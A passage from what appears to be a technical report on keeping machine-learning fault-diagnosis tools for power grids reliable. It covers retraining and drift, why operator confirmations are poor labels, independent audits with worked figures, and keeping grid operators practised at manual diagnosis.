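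New equipment can affect lines that nobody has touched. INL gives the example of a model trained for an area without power generation. If somebody later adds solar panels or other sources there, the grid may behave so differently that the model needs retraining. Using a specialised model for each type of fault increases the work.

A retrained model needs to be compared with the old version case by case, because average accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose each version is right in 950 of 1,000 test cases, but the new one corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but operators have learned to watch for errors that no longer occur and have no experience of the new ones. Stewart and colleagues recommend telling operators how each update changes the model's behaviour.

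ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) warns that models need continuous tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very quickly. It adds that few ERCOT staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning tools. Southern California Edison describes AWARE as constantly learning. But if a model changes every day, no validation applies to the version in use. A utility can avoid this by freezing the version in use, training a new one separately, and running the new one in shadow operation before switching to it.

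A shift in the mix of faults can raise the miss rate of an unchanged model. Suppose a model misses 1% of ordinary short circuits and 10% of faint ones. If faint faults rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall miss rate rises from 1.9% to 4.6%. The utility can calculate the new rate without another test if it originally measured the miss rate for each type well enough and the faults within each type still resemble those it tested.

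Routine monitoring can miss a serious loss of performance. The example utility's tool raises about 21 alarms a month, and anything from 12 to 30 would be normal variation. If the tool began to miss half of all faults, it would raise only about two fewer alarms a month, too small a change to stand out from that variation. Replaying a fixed set of recorded faults every week would reveal a broken data feed or a wrong software version, but not a change in the grid, because the recordings stay the same.

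Software can also warn when incoming data falls outside the range seen in training, as Stewart and colleagues suggest. But this warning may miss a new combination of voltages and currents that are each within their usual range, for example after the network layout changes. The utility therefore needs to link its maintenance and planning records to the validation record, so that a work order for a new transformer prompts a review before the transformer enters service.

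Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating perhaps once a year, as well as after major changes. An annual review can catch gradual changes that did not trigger an earlier review. At 50 faults a year, however, it will provide little new evidence on misses, so most of its value will come from audits and inserted faults.

### Why operators' confirmations make poor labels

Once a tool gives advice, operators accept or reject its diagnoses every day, and their decisions seem to provide labels with no extra work. The operators in the joint-test example accept 60% of the model's errors and reject 3% of its correct diagnoses. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 of their decisions divide on average as follows.

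| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 921.5 | 28.5 | 950 |
| **Model wrong** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 951.5 | 48.5 | 1,000 |

The 4.85% rejection rate in the log is close to the true 5% error rate only by coincidence. Of the 48.5 rejections, 28.5 (59%) are of correct diagnoses, and 30 of the model's 50 errors are logged as confirmed.

Very different models can produce the same log. If operators still reject 3% of correct diagnoses, all three of these combinations give a rejection rate of 4.85%:

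| Model's error rate | Share of errors that operators catch |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95.5% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 21.5% |

A model could therefore become twice as unreliable while its operators became less watchful, and the rejection rate would stay the same.

Retraining on this log could make the model worse. If engineers used only the rejections, treating each as an error to correct, most of those examples would teach the model to abandon a correct diagnosis. If they used the operators' final answers in all 1,000 cases as labels, at least 58.5 would be wrong, so the labels would be less accurate than the model's own diagnoses.

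The damage can also be hard to see. As the model learns to imitate the operators' decisions, the operators will agree with it more often, and the rising acceptance rate will look like progress. Missed faults may never enter the log. Stewart and colleagues give a similar example for fault location, in which mistaken feedback from field technicians retrains a model to ignore certain anomalies. They list this as a kind of cyberattack, but honest mistakes could have the same effect.

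The remedy is an independent audit of rejected diagnoses, accepted diagnoses and cases without an alarm. Reviewers should judge each case blind, as in the original validation, and should not see the operator's answer either. Suppose they check all the rejections and a random 300 of the roughly 950 accepted diagnoses, and find 20 model errors among the rejections and 10 among the accepted cases. Each accepted case in the sample represents about 3.2 cases, so the estimated total is about 52 errors, with a 95% range of roughly 35 to 80. This estimate is less precise than 4.85% appears to be, but it measures the model's errors instead of the operators' reactions.

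Audited cases with a clear answer can become training labels, but the utility should keep some of them out of training to test the next version. The operators' decisions remain useful as a record of how people use the tool. If operators repeatedly reject the tool's diagnoses on one line, for example, that is a good reason to audit that line's cases first.

### Keeping operators able to work without the tool

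Every fallback in the table of stages depends on people who can diagnose faults unaided, and a good tool leaves them little practice. If five shift teams share 50 faults a year, each diagnoses about ten. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a team would need to correct it only about once every two years.

For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 people from Nordic power companies, suppliers and research, and many feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers. One from a transmission company explained that operators now get much of their training by running the system and making decisions. If a computer makes those decisions, the company will have to provide that practice in other ways. Bye adds that new staff may have only ever monitored automation. They would need to learn manual diagnosis from the beginning.

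Operators share some of these concerns. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (2026), Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators with a questionnaire. The operators saw automation as essential for an increasingly volatile grid but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. They were hesitant partly because of past experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

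Svensson's thesis gives detailed figures from what appears to be the same questionnaire. Nine of the 15 operators were dissatisfied with their current support tools and four were satisfied. Nine were optimistic about more automated tools, and 12 expected such tools to make their work more efficient. One complained that tools were "usually not fully tested and developed when put into production". Another wondered whether staff would stay practised in manual procedures or forget how to work without automation.

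These answers mostly concern tools for balancing supply and demand and for calculating grid capacity, so they are only indirect evidence about fault diagnosis. The sample is also small and not random. Contacts at the grid companies passed on the questionnaire, and the companies do not disclose how many operators they employ, so the response rate is unknown. Even in a random sample, nine out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about 32% to 84%. The answers still suggest that operators can want automation but object to how their companies introduce it.

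Some respondents wanted clearer instructions, better handling of alarms and more training for rare events. One asked for the same control-room layout in training as in live operation. A utility could act on these requests and also hold regular simulator sessions without the tool, using recordings of recent faults that the operators on duty did not handle. To replace the lost practice in the example, each team would need about ten such cases a year.

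To keep operators active, Bye suggests giving them good and bad advice in random order, which he calls a wild idea. Deliberately bad advice could cause an accident on a live grid, but the method would work well on a simulator.

Before introducing the tool, the utility should test how well operators diagnose faults without it, then repeat the test with new cases every six months or so. If the scores fall, the utility can add more practice. If the scores stay low, it should withdraw any automatic function that relies on operators to take over, because the operators may no longer be able to do so.
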